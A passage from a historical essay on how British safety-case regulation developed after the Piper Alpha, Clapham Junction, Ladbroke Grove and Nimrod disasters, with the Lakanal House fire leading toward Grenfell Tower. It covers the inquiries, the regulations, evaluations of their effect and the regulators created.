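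Critics of formal acceptance pointed out that it went further than CIMAH. Barrell answered that they had misunderstood Cullen, who had explicitly recommended formal acceptance. He also argued that it would be inconsistent to make a company demonstrate its safety and then not decide whether it had succeeded. He thought offshore workers needed the extra assurance because they were isolated and an accident could quickly spread across the whole installation. *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases* (Mansfield, 1992) gives figures that support this. People spent about 4,000 hours a year on an offshore installation, compared with about 2,000 at an onshore site, and an installation was often smaller than a football field.

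Ministers made the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations in November 1992, and they came into force on 31 May 1993. Operators of existing installations had until 30 November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted. HSE raised serious concerns in written "issue notes" and would not reject a case until the company had a chance to resolve them. By March 1995 it had sent 13 notes about problems that would prevent acceptance and 575 about problems that might. Operators completed the change to the new regime in November 1995, according to *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996), an article by an HSE official.

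### How much the disaster caused

Before the fire, Britain showed little sign of being about to adopt this system. Ministers had decided in 1980 to leave the Department of Energy in charge and had not changed their minds by July 1988. They set up an inquiry within a week of the fire, accepted its report on the day it was published and made the regulations two years later. Barrell saw this as part of a pattern, writing that it often takes a major accident to make industry and government face the weaknesses in their regulations.

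Wakeham explained the change differently. When the Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked why ministers had not acted on the Burgoyne report, Wakeham said the industry had since become more complex and HSE more capable. If those were the main reasons, the government might eventually have transferred responsibility without a disaster. But both changes were gradual, and neither had led ministers to act during the previous eight years. Wakeham also needed an explanation that did not make the 1980 decision look like a mistake.

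The speed of the reform depended heavily on earlier work by others. Cullen recommended that the offshore safety case broadly follow regulation 7 of CIMAH, which set out what a chemical site's safety report had to contain. HSE had years of experience assessing those reports, and the 1974 Act already contained the power to make new regulations. Wakeham told MPs that Cullen's recommendations drew on the industry's existing best practice, and Vielvoye found that operators had been preparing for formal safety assessments before Cullen's report came out.

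Officials had no such model after Sea Gem, and they took until 1980 to write the detailed rules. After Flixborough, HSE had to work out what a hazard survey should contain and try it on real sites before it could legislate. But Piper Alpha also killed more people, 167 compared with 13 on Sea Gem and 28 at Flixborough, so greater public shock may explain some of the extra speed.

Piper Alpha's clearest effect on the law was the requirement that the regulator accept an offshore safety case. Without the fire, CIMAH-style reports might still have spread offshore, perhaps through Norway's example. But chemical sites have had safety reports since the 1980s, and British law still does not require the regulator to accept them. An offshore regime that developed gradually from the same model would probably have left out acceptance too.

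At an international workshop hosted by NIST, the American standards institute, a working group on production facilities concluded that a safety case exactly as Cullen proposed was not generally necessary. The group had technical reasons, since Gulf of Mexico platforms were often smaller and simpler than those in the North Sea. Its conclusion still suggests that Cullen's proposal was not obviously right enough for governments to adopt it on its merits alone.

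### What the 1995 evaluation found

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) combined five studies, three of them by researchers at Aberdeen University. These researchers interviewed 78 people at 16 oil and gas companies, five drilling companies and four contractors. Most managers supported safety cases, although many complained about paperwork. Nine of the 21 oil and drilling companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. The disaster and inquiry had therefore changed some companies before the law required it, though those companies may have been anticipating the law.

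The researchers estimated that the industry spent £2.3–2.6 billion between 1988 and 1995 on changes connected with Cullen's inquiry. They attributed about half, £1.19–1.36 billion, to the safety case regulations. The financial benefits that companies could measure were still small. HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6–4.6 billion over 15 years, with £1.1 billion coming from a lower risk of catastrophe and the rest from fewer ordinary accidents. It expected the regulations to cost at least £1.55 billion over the same period, more than the forecast benefit from the lower risk of catastrophe alone.

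The researchers also collected 1,102 questionnaires from offshore workers, mostly at heliports. About 72 per cent said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. But more than one in five thought that HSE was responsible for writing the safety cases, although the system depended on companies writing their own.

HSE's most striking result came from 13 installations. The improvements planned in their safety cases would cut the expected number of deaths across all 13 from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of that reduction, and the other ten together for about half a death a year.

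These numbers are weak evidence that the regulations saved lives. They are risk estimates from the companies' own safety cases, and some of the work had not yet been done. HSE selected cases that contained enough data, and it had no comparison group of installations without the regulations. Companies that wanted acceptance also had a reason to present a low final risk. HSE acknowledged that other laws, business decisions and the industry's own response to Piper Alpha had probably contributed to the reduction.

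Whyte (1999) was much more critical in *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety*. After interviewing offshore workers, managers and inspectors, Whyte argued that the new system had failed to protect workers and that HSE had let it deteriorate while the industry cut costs. The thesis takes an openly Marxist approach and relies on people's accounts of safety, so it cannot show how the risk of a major accident had changed. But HSE later found problems too, in an inspection programme that covered about 100 installations and was published in 2007. Paterson reports that the quality of maintenance management varied widely, even between installations run by the same company, and that some companies could not keep track of equipment that was defective or overdue for maintenance. A safety case that relies on such equipment may no longer describe the installation accurately, even though the regulator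 has accepted it.

### The 2005 and 2015 revisions

The 1992 regulations required operators to resubmit each safety case every three years and get it accepted again. By 2004 companies increasingly saw this as excessive bureaucracy, and each round seemed to achieve less than the one before. HSE replaced the regulations in 2005, introducing the present five-yearly review and requiring operators to describe how they had consulted their workers. In new guidance, HSE told companies to match the detail of their risk assessments to the size and complexity of the risk, and to stop leaving the work to consultants.

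The 2015 revision followed the Macondo blowout, which destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. The European Union responded with a directive in 2013, and Britain implemented it through the current offshore regulations. Thompson and Taylor explain in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* that the directive introduced safety cases throughout the European offshore industry. After a disaster in American waters, European countries that had not had an accident like Piper Alpha therefore adopted an approach close to Britain's.

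## Clapham Junction, 1988, privatisation and the first railway safety cases

On 12 December 1988, five months after Piper Alpha, three trains collided near Clapham Junction in south London and 35 people died. The public inquiry that followed did not recommend safety cases. Ministers made regulations in 1994 that required railway companies to have them, as a result of the government's decision to privatise British Rail, the state-owned company that ran almost the whole network. People often attribute the railway safety case to Clapham instead, and the order of events does resemble the offshore story.

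### The loose wire and the missing check

The signals on this line turned red automatically. When a train entered a section of track, its wheels short-circuited a current running through the rails. A relay, a switch worked by an electromagnet, then cut the power that kept the signal at green or yellow. Anthony Hidden, who led the inquiry, explained in its report, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (1989), that one stray wire stopped this system from working.

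On Sunday 27 November 1988, a senior technician was rewiring a signal as part of a scheme to replace old equipment around Waterloo station. He should have removed a wire that ran from a relay to a fuse. Instead, he detached it only at the relay and pushed it aside without cutting it back or insulating it. Two weeks later, while replacing the next relay along, he disturbed the wire and it touched its old terminal. Current could now bypass the relay that should have turned the signal red.

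The next morning, the driver of a train from Basingstoke saw a signal change to red just before he reached it. He stopped at the following signal to telephone the signalman, trusting that the signal behind him would protect his train. That signal did not stay red, and a train from Poole came round a curve and ran into the back of his. The Poole train then struck an empty train going the other way. All the dead had been in the front two coaches of the Poole train. Nearly 500 other people were injured.

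A British Rail instruction issued in 1987 required a wire count, which would have revealed the mistake. In a wire count, someone compares the number of wires on each terminal with the circuit diagram. Good practice was for someone other than the installer to do it. The engineer in charge of testing had the time and staff to do a wire count that Sunday but did not, and the supervisor spent the day working with his gang on the track. Many testers believed the instruction was not yet in force.

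The technician had taken one day off in 13 weeks. Hidden concluded that constant work had dulled the technician's concentration, so that after an interruption he wrongly believed he had finished the job. Hidden did not think the technician was physically exhausted. Many of his colleagues worked similar hours. Labour's transport spokesman, John Prescott, told MPs that a third of the signalling staff on the scheme had gone 13 weeks without a day off (Hansard, 1989).

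Managers had also had warnings. In November 1985, three signalling failures occurred at Oxted in Surrey, and a wire count could have exposed one of the faults. The region's managers ordered a new testing instruction, which took 18 months to appear. They also set up a team to train testers, but the team trained nobody. Poor testing caused five dangerous signalling failures in the region in each year from 1985 to 1987.

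### What Hidden recommended

Hidden made 93 recommendations, none of them for a safety case. In most, he told British Rail to do particular things better, such as carrying out wire counts, training its testers, limiting overtime and reporting dangerous signalling failures up to board level. He also wanted independent audits of all safety-related work. A large group of recommendations dealt with the emergency services.

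Recommendation 46 concerned automatic train protection (ATP), equipment that stops a train if the driver passes a red signal. British Rail had decided to introduce it in November 1988, a month before the crash. It planned a version that would protect about 80 per cent of passenger miles for around £140 million, and expected the work to take ten years. Hidden wanted it finished within five years of a system being chosen. He was worried by the history of an older device, which sounds a warning in the driver's cab. Within days of the 1952 Harrow crash, which killed 112 people, British Rail had announced that it would introduce the device widely, but it had still not installed it everywhere. ATP would not have prevented the Clapham crash, because it takes its information from the signalling system and would have repeated its error.

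Hidden wanted outsiders to approve more of the railway's equipment, rather than a company's argument that it was safe. The Road and Rail Traffic Act 1933 already required the transport secretary's approval before a railway brought certain new works into use. The Railway Inspectorate, then part of the Department of Transport, inspected the works on his behalf. The law was weak in practice. British Rail had notified the inspectorate of only two parts of the Waterloo scheme, and the penalty for breaking the rule was £20 a day. Hidden believed that more senior managers would have planned the scheme if all of it had needed approval. He recommended that the government clarify which works needed approval and extend the requirement to rolling stock. Parliament created a new power to require such approvals in the Transport and Works Act 1992, so this proposal became law separately from the safety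 case.

Cecil Parkinson, who had set up the Piper Alpha inquiry as energy secretary, was transport secretary when Hidden reported. He promised to widen the inspectorate's powers and recruit four more inspectors, on top of eight already planned after an earlier inquiry. His statement to MPs did not mention safety cases. When the MP Simon Hughes asked for a larger and more independent inspectorate, Parkinson agreed that numbers should rise but said the quality of day-to-day supervision mattered more.

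By February 1990 British Rail had accepted every recommendation that applied to it, as the transport minister Michael Portillo reported in Hansard (1990). By November 1992, still without any law on safety cases, it had implemented or was implementing all of them, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard's *Clapham junction accident*.

A safety case might not have prevented the crash. Hidden pointed out that an outsider who read British Rail's instructions could have thought it had a safe system for installing and testing signals, but staff were not following those instructions. A safety case based on them would have contained the same mistake. It would have helped only if it had led someone to check what the technicians were doing. The 1994 regulations did require companies to arrange audits and record what they did about the findings.

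### From privatisation to the 1994 regulations

While British Rail owned both the track and the trains, its managers could settle safety questions that involved both. Privatisation would split it into about 100 organisations. A new company, Railtrack, would take over the track and signals, and other companies would run the trains. A Health and Safety Commission paper listed in The National Archives' *Privatisation of British Rail* (1991) shows that the Commission was considering the consequences by that year.

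In July 1992, the transport minister Roger Freeman said that the government was asking the Commission to study the safety implications of its privatisation plans and make detailed recommendations (Hansard, 1992). The Commission's chairman, Sir John Cullen (not the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry), warned potential rail contractors that accidents could become more frequent and more serious without tight controls. The Independent reported his concern that some of the new companies might have little or no experience of running a railway.

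The Commission published its report, *Ensuring Safety on Britain's Railways*, in 1993. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* followed on 3 February 1994 and came into force on 28 February, about a month before Railtrack took over the network. According to their preamble, they give effect "without modifications" to the Commission's proposals. The legal powers it lists for the transport secretary include section 15 of the 1974 Act, which was also the power behind the offshore regulations, and a power from European law covering "arrangements for access to rail infrastructure". A law meant only to prevent another Clapham would hardly have needed the European power, which was needed because companies would be sharing the same track.

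A 1991 European directive required railways to keep separate accounts for infrastructure and operations, but let each country decide whether to separate the organisations themselves. Britain therefore did not have to break up its railway to comply. Guy Hoedts of the French railway SNCF explained these rules at a conference in October 1993, and his slides appear in the International Railway Safety Council's *Index of 1993 Conference Papers* (1993).

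The offshore regulations of 1992 gave the Commission a recent model. Like them, the railway regulations required acceptance of each safety case and a review every three years. The railway regulations also made it an offence to depart from an accepted safety case, with a defence like the one offshore companies have today. Allison led HSE's general safety policy from 1992 to mid-1994, while HSE was developing the railway rules, and then headed its Offshore Safety Division.

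### Railtrack as judge of its customers

The 1994 regulations banned anyone from running trains or stations without an accepted safety case. HSE decided whether to accept the case of the "infrastructure controller", which on most of the network meant Railtrack. Railtrack then decided whether to accept the train operators' cases, and had to do so at least 28 days before they started running trains. It could not accept anyone else's case until HSE had accepted its own. Companies already operating had two years to comply.

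HSE had to be satisfied with the whole case for health and safety, while Railtrack had to consider only the procedures that could affect its own safety duties, and whether they would enable it to meet those duties if the operator followed them properly. For example, if an operator's safety case covered how it trained drivers to read signals and how its catering staff handled boiling water, Railtrack had to examine the driver training, because a badly trained driver could cause a collision on its track. It could probably ignore the section on boiling water, and no other body had to accept that part of the case.

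Critics saw a conflict of interest. Railtrack earned money by charging operators to use its track, so refusing an operator's safety case could mean losing a customer. It also had a financial reason to make operators pay for safety. For example, if either better signals or slower trains would reduce a risk, slower trains might cost Railtrack less.

The argument for the arrangement was that Railtrack had safety duties of its own and could not meet them without knowing how the operators ran their trains. Hoedts reported that other European railways were similarly asking for the infrastructure manager to make a "stronger assessment of competence" under proposed European licensing rules. In Hansard's *Railway safety*, Freeman defended Railtrack's role by saying that the new regime would maintain and improve an already high standard of safety. John Gunnell, the Labour MP who had questioned him,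 complained that privatisation had already abolished the central fund for driver training. In 1996 another transport minister, John Watts, told MPs that the government had implemented the Commission's recommendations in full and that HSE's inspectors would continue to monitor the railway (Hansard, 1996).

The regulations also required Railtrack to keep a record of how it had examined each case and to send HSE a copy of every case it accepted. If Railtrack refused a case, the operator could ask the transport secretary to accept it instead, and he had to take account of any advice from the Commission. Passengers had no equivalent appeal if Railtrack was too lenient. They depended on HSE to notice the problem and use its general powers.

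Leaving these decisions to Railtrack may also have suited HSE, which was short of time. Allison reports that HSE had received 216 offshore safety cases by November 1993 and was slow to assess them at first.

### The crash or the break-up

Privatisation explains the timing of the safety case regulations much better than the Clapham crash does. British Rail operated for five years after the crash without them. Ministers asked the Commission for its study because they planned to privatise the railway, and the regulations took effect just before Railtrack began work. Privatisation also explains much of the regulations' content. They cover at length who controls the infrastructure, who accepts whose safety case and how companies must cooperate. The failures at Clapham happened within one department of British Rail, so these rules would have done little to prevent them.

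But privatisation does not fully explain the regulations. They also applied to railways that ran both their own track and their own trains, such as the London Underground, which ministers were not breaking up. If the only aim had been to manage relations between the new companies, ministers could have left these railways out. Privatisation also does not explain why the Commission chose safety cases over an alternative such as detailed rules. The most likely reason is the offshore regime, which existed because of Piper Alpha.

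Clapham had a more indirect influence. The University of Reading's *Conference presentations next week* includes it among the disasters of 1987–89 that helped to make public opinion more important to regulators. Within a few years of the crash, the Railway Inspectorate moved from the Department of Transport to HSE. Prescott had called for an inspectorate outside the department, although Hidden had not recommended it. The move put the railways under the regulator that was introducing safety cases offshore.

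The crash may also have made British Rail more willing to adopt safety cases. David Rayner, a member of its board, gave a paper on risk management and safety case practice at the October 1993 conference, four months before the regulations. But the Commission had already reported, so British Rail may have been preparing for the new law.

The crash changed how the railway managed safety. Simon French, chief inspector at the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), called it "a turning point" in Railnews (2018). But after errors in signalling work led to a collision at Waterloo in 2017, RAIB warned in *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) that the industry might be forgetting some of the lessons of Clapham.

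Privatisation, not Clapham, was therefore the main cause of the railway safety case law, and an offshore disaster influenced its form. Without the crash, ministers would still have needed a way to keep a divided railway safe, and the Commission would still have had the offshore model. British Rail would have carried out Hidden's recommendations even if it had not been privatised, but there is no sign that a safety case law was on its way in 1994. A count of approval regimes introduced within ten years of a disaster in the same industry would still include this one.

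## Ladbroke Grove, 1999, and the end of the railway safety case

By October 1999, British law had required railway companies to have accepted safety cases for more than five years. On the morning of 5 October, two passenger trains collided head-on at Ladbroke Grove, just outside Paddington station in London. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 400, according to *Ladbroke Grove 25 years* (Turner, 2024), an article for the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which now regulates railway safety. The crash changed who judged the safety cases. In 2006 ministers replaced railway safety cases altogether, for reasons that had little to do with any accident.

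### The decision against automatic train protection

Automatic train protection (ATP), which Hidden had urged British Rail to install faster, would have stopped the train that passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove. British Rail tested it on two routes, one of them the Great Western main line from Paddington, and found that it cost far more than expected. By 1994 the estimated cost of extending ATP across the network was about £14 million for each death prevented, several times what the railway normally spent to save a life. In 1995 ministers accepted advice not to extend it.

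If the railway had valued preventing a death at £2 million, for example, ATP would have cost seven times as much as it was worth. Whether that counts as "grossly disproportionate" is a matter of judgement. Thames Trains, which ran local services from Paddington, later commissioned its own study, which also found that the cost of fitting ATP to its trains outweighed the benefit.

The industry developed a cheaper device instead, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). Transmitters between the rails switch on when a signal is red, and equipment on a train that passes over them applies the brakes. A second pair of transmitters before the signal triggers the brakes on trains approaching too fast. Unlike ATP, TPWS does not supervise a train's speed continuously, and it cannot always stop a very fast train before it reaches danger.

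### Southall, two years earlier

On 19 September 1997, an express from Swansea to Paddington passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died. The driver had missed two caution signals and saw the red one too late to stop.

The express had two devices that could have helped, but neither was working. Staff had switched off the older system, which sounds a warning in the cab, because of a fault. The train also carried ATP because it ran on one of the trial routes, but the operator, Great Western Trains, had not made sure that a driver qualified to use it was on board. No rule clearly stopped the company from running a fast passenger train without either device.

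Ministers appointed Professor John Uff, an engineer and barrister, to lead a public inquiry, but criminal proceedings delayed it for almost two years. Great Western pleaded guilty to a safety offence and paid a £1.5 million fine. Uff's hearings began in September 1999, about two weeks before the crash at Ladbroke Grove. He reported in February 2000, so any lessons he drew about how companies managed safety came too late to help prevent that crash.

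In August 1999, before Uff reported, ministers made the Railway Safety Regulations, which required the industry to install TPWS or something better by the start of 2004. This was two months before the Ladbroke Grove crash, though people sometimes attribute the law to it. Southall probably made the regulations easier to pass, but the industry had been working on TPWS since the decision against ATP.

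### Signal SN109

At about 8.06 am on 5 October 1999, a three-coach Thames Trains diesel left Paddington for Bedwyn in Wiltshire. Signal SN109 was at red to hold it back while a Great Western express came the other way. The driver passed the signal and kept accelerating. The points beyond it were set to lead his train onto the express's line, and the two trains collided at a combined speed of about 130 miles per hour. Diesel from the Thames train's tanks caught fire. Both drivers were among the dead.

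Lord Cullen again led the public inquiry. He had no account from the driver, but thought the driver had probably believed the signal allowed him to proceed. The signal, SN109, was on a gantry above the tracks alongside signals for other lines. Its lights were arranged unusually, and bridges and overhead electrical equipment hid parts of it from approaching drivers. The sun was low behind the train and shone directly on the signals, which could have made an unlit yellow lamp look lit.

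The driver had qualified two weeks earlier. Cullen found the driver's training inadequate, and nobody had told him that other drivers had repeatedly passed this signal at red. *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0*, an article by the trade union law firm Thompsons, counts his mistake as the ninth at the signal in just over five years.

Railtrack knew about these incidents. In 1998 Great Western's director of operations and safety wrote to Railtrack asking what it would do about the signal. Several working groups discussed the problem without solving it. Railtrack should also have convened a signal sighting committee, made up of specialists who check whether drivers can see a signal properly. Cullen strongly criticised its managers for repeatedly failing to do so.

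### Why accepted safety cases did not prevent the crash

Two acceptance decisions were meant to protect the public from these weaknesses. HSE had accepted Railtrack's safety case, and Railtrack had accepted that of Thames Trains. Railtrack's assessment had to cover driver training, but a company checking another's training procedures on paper could easily miss what instructors were leaving out.

The failure over SN109 was different, because Railtrack had a suitable procedure and did not use it. The permit system on Piper Alpha and the wire count at Clapham had failed in much the same way. By the time of Ladbroke Grove, however, the law required railway companies to follow their safety cases and arrange audits. These duties could work only if an auditor or inspector noticed that the committees were not meeting and insisted that Railtrack act.

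HSE's Railway Inspectorate, the independent regulator, had accepted Railtrack's own safety case and had not got the signal fixed. In evidence to the inquiry, HSE acknowledged that the inspectorate had been short of staff, had not pursued problems vigorously enough and had trusted the companies too much. This admission weakens the simplest explanation of the crash, that Railtrack had a conflict of interest and an independent regulator would have acted.

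Cullen published his findings in two parts. The first, on 19 June 2001, dealt with the causes of the crash and made 89 recommendations on subjects including driver training, signals and carriage design. The second followed on 20 September and made 74 recommendations on safety management and regulation, according to WiredGov's *Rail Inquiries*, an official progress report. These recommendations covered contractors, safety leadership, HSE and safety cases. Cullen wanted to keep safety cases but improve them, and he wanted HSE to remain the safety regulator.

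Thompsons considers the chapter on management and safety culture the most important in the second report. Cullen was not allowed to consider who should own the railways, but he could examine the effects of privatisation. Splitting the industry into so many companies had made it harder for any of them to deal with a shared problem such as SN109. Each safety case describes how one company manages its own risks, so even good safety cases could leave such a problem unsolved if the companies did not work together.

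Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded* reported that ministers immediately accepted all 74 recommendations. Cullen had also asked the Health and Safety Commission to publish a report on compliance after six months and to review progress regularly after that. By the time of the progress report, the industry considered that it had completed its work on 86 of the first report's 89 recommendations.

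### Acceptance moves to the regulator

The most important change to railway safety cases came before either of Cullen's reports. The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000 took effect on 31 December 2000, less than fifteen months after the crash. Train operators now needed HSE, rather than Railtrack, to accept their safety cases.

Critics had objected to Railtrack's role from the beginning, but the crash seems to have turned their criticism into a government commitment. Within days, John Prescott, by then the deputy prime minister responsible for transport, announced that he intended to take the main safety functions away from Railtrack. It is less clear how much preparation HSE had already done. If it was already reviewing the 1994 regulations, the crash may mainly have brought the change forward.

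The reform was also much easier than the one that followed Piper Alpha, which took more than four years to become law. HSE was already assessing Railtrack's safety case and had years of experience with offshore ones, so ministers did not have to invent a new kind of document or create a new regulator. They could tighten the existing approval regime quickly, before an inquiry had explained the disaster. The disadvantage was that they gave HSE more responsibility before Cullen had reported on the weaknesses of its inspectorate.

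Railtrack also lost its standards department, which became a separate body called Railway Safety and then, in 2003, the Rail Safety and Standards Board. Maxwell, in *Ladbroke Grove 25 years*, another article in ORR's series, recalls joining the department shortly after the crash and revising the standard on signal sighting as Cullen's first report approached. Railtrack went into administration two weeks after Cullen's second report. Ladbroke Grove had damaged its reputation, but its finances collapsed after a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield in October 2000, killing four people and leading to expensive repairs across the network.

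Cullen had also recommended an independent body to investigate accidents. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2003, and the Rail Accident Investigation Branch began work in 2005. Turner describes the result as a division of work between the standards board, the accident investigators and the regulator. The standards board and the investigation branch are the institutional changes easiest to trace to the inquiry, and both still exist.

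Cullen and Uff jointly published a third report, on train protection, in March 2001. They supported TPWS as a temporary solution but wanted a European form of ATP on lines where trains ran faster than 100 miles per hour. According to ORR, the inquiries made about 200 recommendations, 28 of them on train protection, and the industry and government had "closed or addressed" every one, which does not mean they carried out each one as written. More than twenty years later, most of Britain's main lines still relied on TPWS.

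### From safety cases to safety certificates

In April 2004 the European Union adopted a directive on railway safety, partly to keep railways safe and partly to help train companies compete across borders. A company that wanted to run trains in several countries could face different safety rules and a different approval process in each, and governments could use these differences to protect their national railways. The directive introduced a common system in which each train operator would need a safety certificate and each company that managed track would need a safety authorisation. Every country would also need a safety authority and an independent accident investigator, which Britain was already setting up.

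Britain implemented the directive through the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006, which replaced the safety case regulations that October. Ministers had also been worried about the rising cost of the railway after Hatfield. In a 2004 White Paper they proposed moving safety regulation from HSE to the Office of Rail Regulation, as ORR was then called, so that one body would oversee both safety and the industry's finances. The transfer happened in April 2006, although Cullen had wanted HSE to keep the job.

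The new system dropped the term "safety case", but in two respects it changed less than that suggests. It was still an approval regime, in which a company could not run trains or manage track without a certificate or authorisation that the regulator could refuse to issue. Companies also still had to assess their risks and reduce them as far as was reasonably practicable.

However, a company no longer had to present a complete argument, based on evidence, that its operation was safe. Instead, it applied for a certificate by describing its safety management system (its arrangements for finding and controlling risks) and showing that the system met a list of requirements. It then had to keep that system working. The application could be shorter and easier to compare with those from other countries.

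The 2006 regulations also replaced the system under which the regulator approved new works and rolling stock, a system Hidden had wanted to strengthen after Clapham. Projects outside the European rules on technical compatibility no longer needed the regulator's approval. Instead, the company had to appoint an independent and competent person to check that the design was safe.

European law explains only part of this change. The directive allowed governments to leave out metros, but Britain replaced safety cases on the London Underground as well, even though no foreign company was waiting to run trains there. A wish for simpler and cheaper regulation better explains that decision. It could also be reasonable on safety grounds, since two regulatory systems might have confused companies that used both networks.

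Safety cases came to the railway with privatisation. Ministers abandoned them because of the European single market and a drive to control costs, not because an accident had discredited them. The inquiry into Ladbroke Grove, the worst crash of the period, had supported keeping them, but they lasted only five years after its second report. The crash had a quick and lasting effect on who approved railway companies, but it did not preserve the requirement for those companies to make a safety case. That requirement remained in force offshore.

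## Nimrod and Grenfell Tower: disasters and safety cases from 2006 to 2026

In 2006, the year ministers ended railway safety cases, a fire destroyed a Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and led to a new regulator for military flying. In 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people, and Parliament later required safety cases for tall residential buildings in England. Officials had received written safety warnings years before each fire and had changed little.

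### The safety case for Nimrod XV230

XV230 was a Nimrod MR2, a reconnaissance aircraft that had entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1969. On 2 September 2006 it refuelled in mid-air. Some fuel probably overflowed, ran back along the fuselage and seeped into a compartment with a pipe carrying very hot air. The fuel ignited. The crew could not reach the compartment, which had no fire suppression system, and the aircraft exploded.

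The defence secretary asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. In its executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he traced the danger to three design decisions: fitting the hot pipe in about 1969, connecting an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979, and making mid-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989.

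Military regulations had required safety cases since September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team that managed the fleet prepared the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that competent work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

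The regulator created after the review lists some of the errors in the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. The safety case's writers:

- credited the compartment with a fire detection and suppression system, although it had neither
- assumed that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines were starting, although crews used it throughout the flight
- relied on the pipe's insulation, although there were gaps in it and some sections had none
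- put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and aircraft on operations had about one a fortnight by 2006

A regulator could not have found these mistakes by checking only the reasoning. The argument that a suppression system would limit a fire is sound if the system exists, but someone had to look inside the aircraft to learn that it did not. Crews and mechanics could have corrected most of the mistakes, but very few people at the Nimrod's base, RAF Kinloss, knew the safety case existed. The only computer with full access to it was at a BAE site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

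The people checking the work did not find the errors either. BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and the fatal one was both. According to Haddon-Cave, the company deliberately hid from its customer how much work was unfinished. The ministry's team then rated the fire hazard "tolerable", and QinetiQ approved BAE's work without reading any of its reports. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

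No independent regulator had to accept this safety case. The team that signed it off was also responsible for keeping the Nimrods flying and for saving money. The accident is therefore weak evidence against requiring an outside body to accept safety cases, although HSE's acceptance of Railtrack's safety case had not led Railtrack to fix signal SN109.

### The warnings about the Nimrod fleet

In July 1998 a review team warned the RAF that the Nimrod force was threatening safety by trying to maintain its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. In a chapter called *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave quotes the notes of a meeting that dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry then ordered its logistics organisation to cut costs by 20 per cent over about five years, while the wars in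 Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demands on the aircraft.

A more specific warning came in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". He blamed the ministry's structure, culture and procedures, as well as ten named individuals. He did not think officials were indifferent to safety, and he rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach" to it.

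The ministry could also have learned from the railways. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry. One railway inspector told Cullen that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector said that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground. Cullen published this evidence in 2001, while BAE was starting work on the Nimrod safety case.

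### A new regulator for military aircraft

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but change how it produced them. He recommended short, readable documents that the services or their regulator would write themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because the old name encouraged writers to start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The aim would be to give reasonable confirmation that risks were as low as reasonably practicable.

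In December 2009 ministers accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, according to *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave's statement welcoming the decision (2009). The Military Aviation Authority began work early the next year. It had 250 staff by 2014, but only 70 filled new posts, according to AIN's *Teething troubles beset new UK military air safety regime* (2014). The rest had moved from other safety jobs in the ministry. In *About us*, the Military Aviation Authority attributes its creation to the review. The 1998 warning and the 2004 duct failure had led to no comparable reform, so the accident very probably caused this one.

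The Military Aviation Authority did not adopt everything Haddon-Cave had proposed for safety cases. It kept the name "safety case" and still defines one as an argument that a system "is safe". He had proposed that the regulator should own the document, but the authority makes the aircraft's operators responsible for it, much as offshore law does. Its auditors later found that people still understood safety cases poorly. Too often the documents were collections of evidence with no argument connecting them.

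The lessons also spread beyond the armed forces. ONR's guide for nuclear inspectors has an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave told nuclear engineers that safety cases were "invaluable" if people used them properly.

### From Lakanal House to Grenfell Tower

On 3 July 2009, six people died in a fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London. After the inquests, the coroner wrote to the communities secretary, Eric Pickles. In *Lakanal House fire 3 July 2009*, Kirkham (2013) recommended a review of Approved Document B, the official guidance on meeting the fire safety requirements of the building regulations. She called it "a most difficult document to use" and asked for clear guidance on how fire spreads over the outside of a building. She also wanted national guidance on when residents should stay in their flats during a fire, and asked the government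 to encourage landlords to consider fitting sprinklers.

In his reply that May, Pickles (2013) said research was under way and he expected a new edition of the guidance in 2016/17. His officials had already written to social landlords about sprinklers after another fatal fire. He rejected a proposal to make owners keep information for firefighters at each tall block, calling such a rule "unnecessary and disproportionate".

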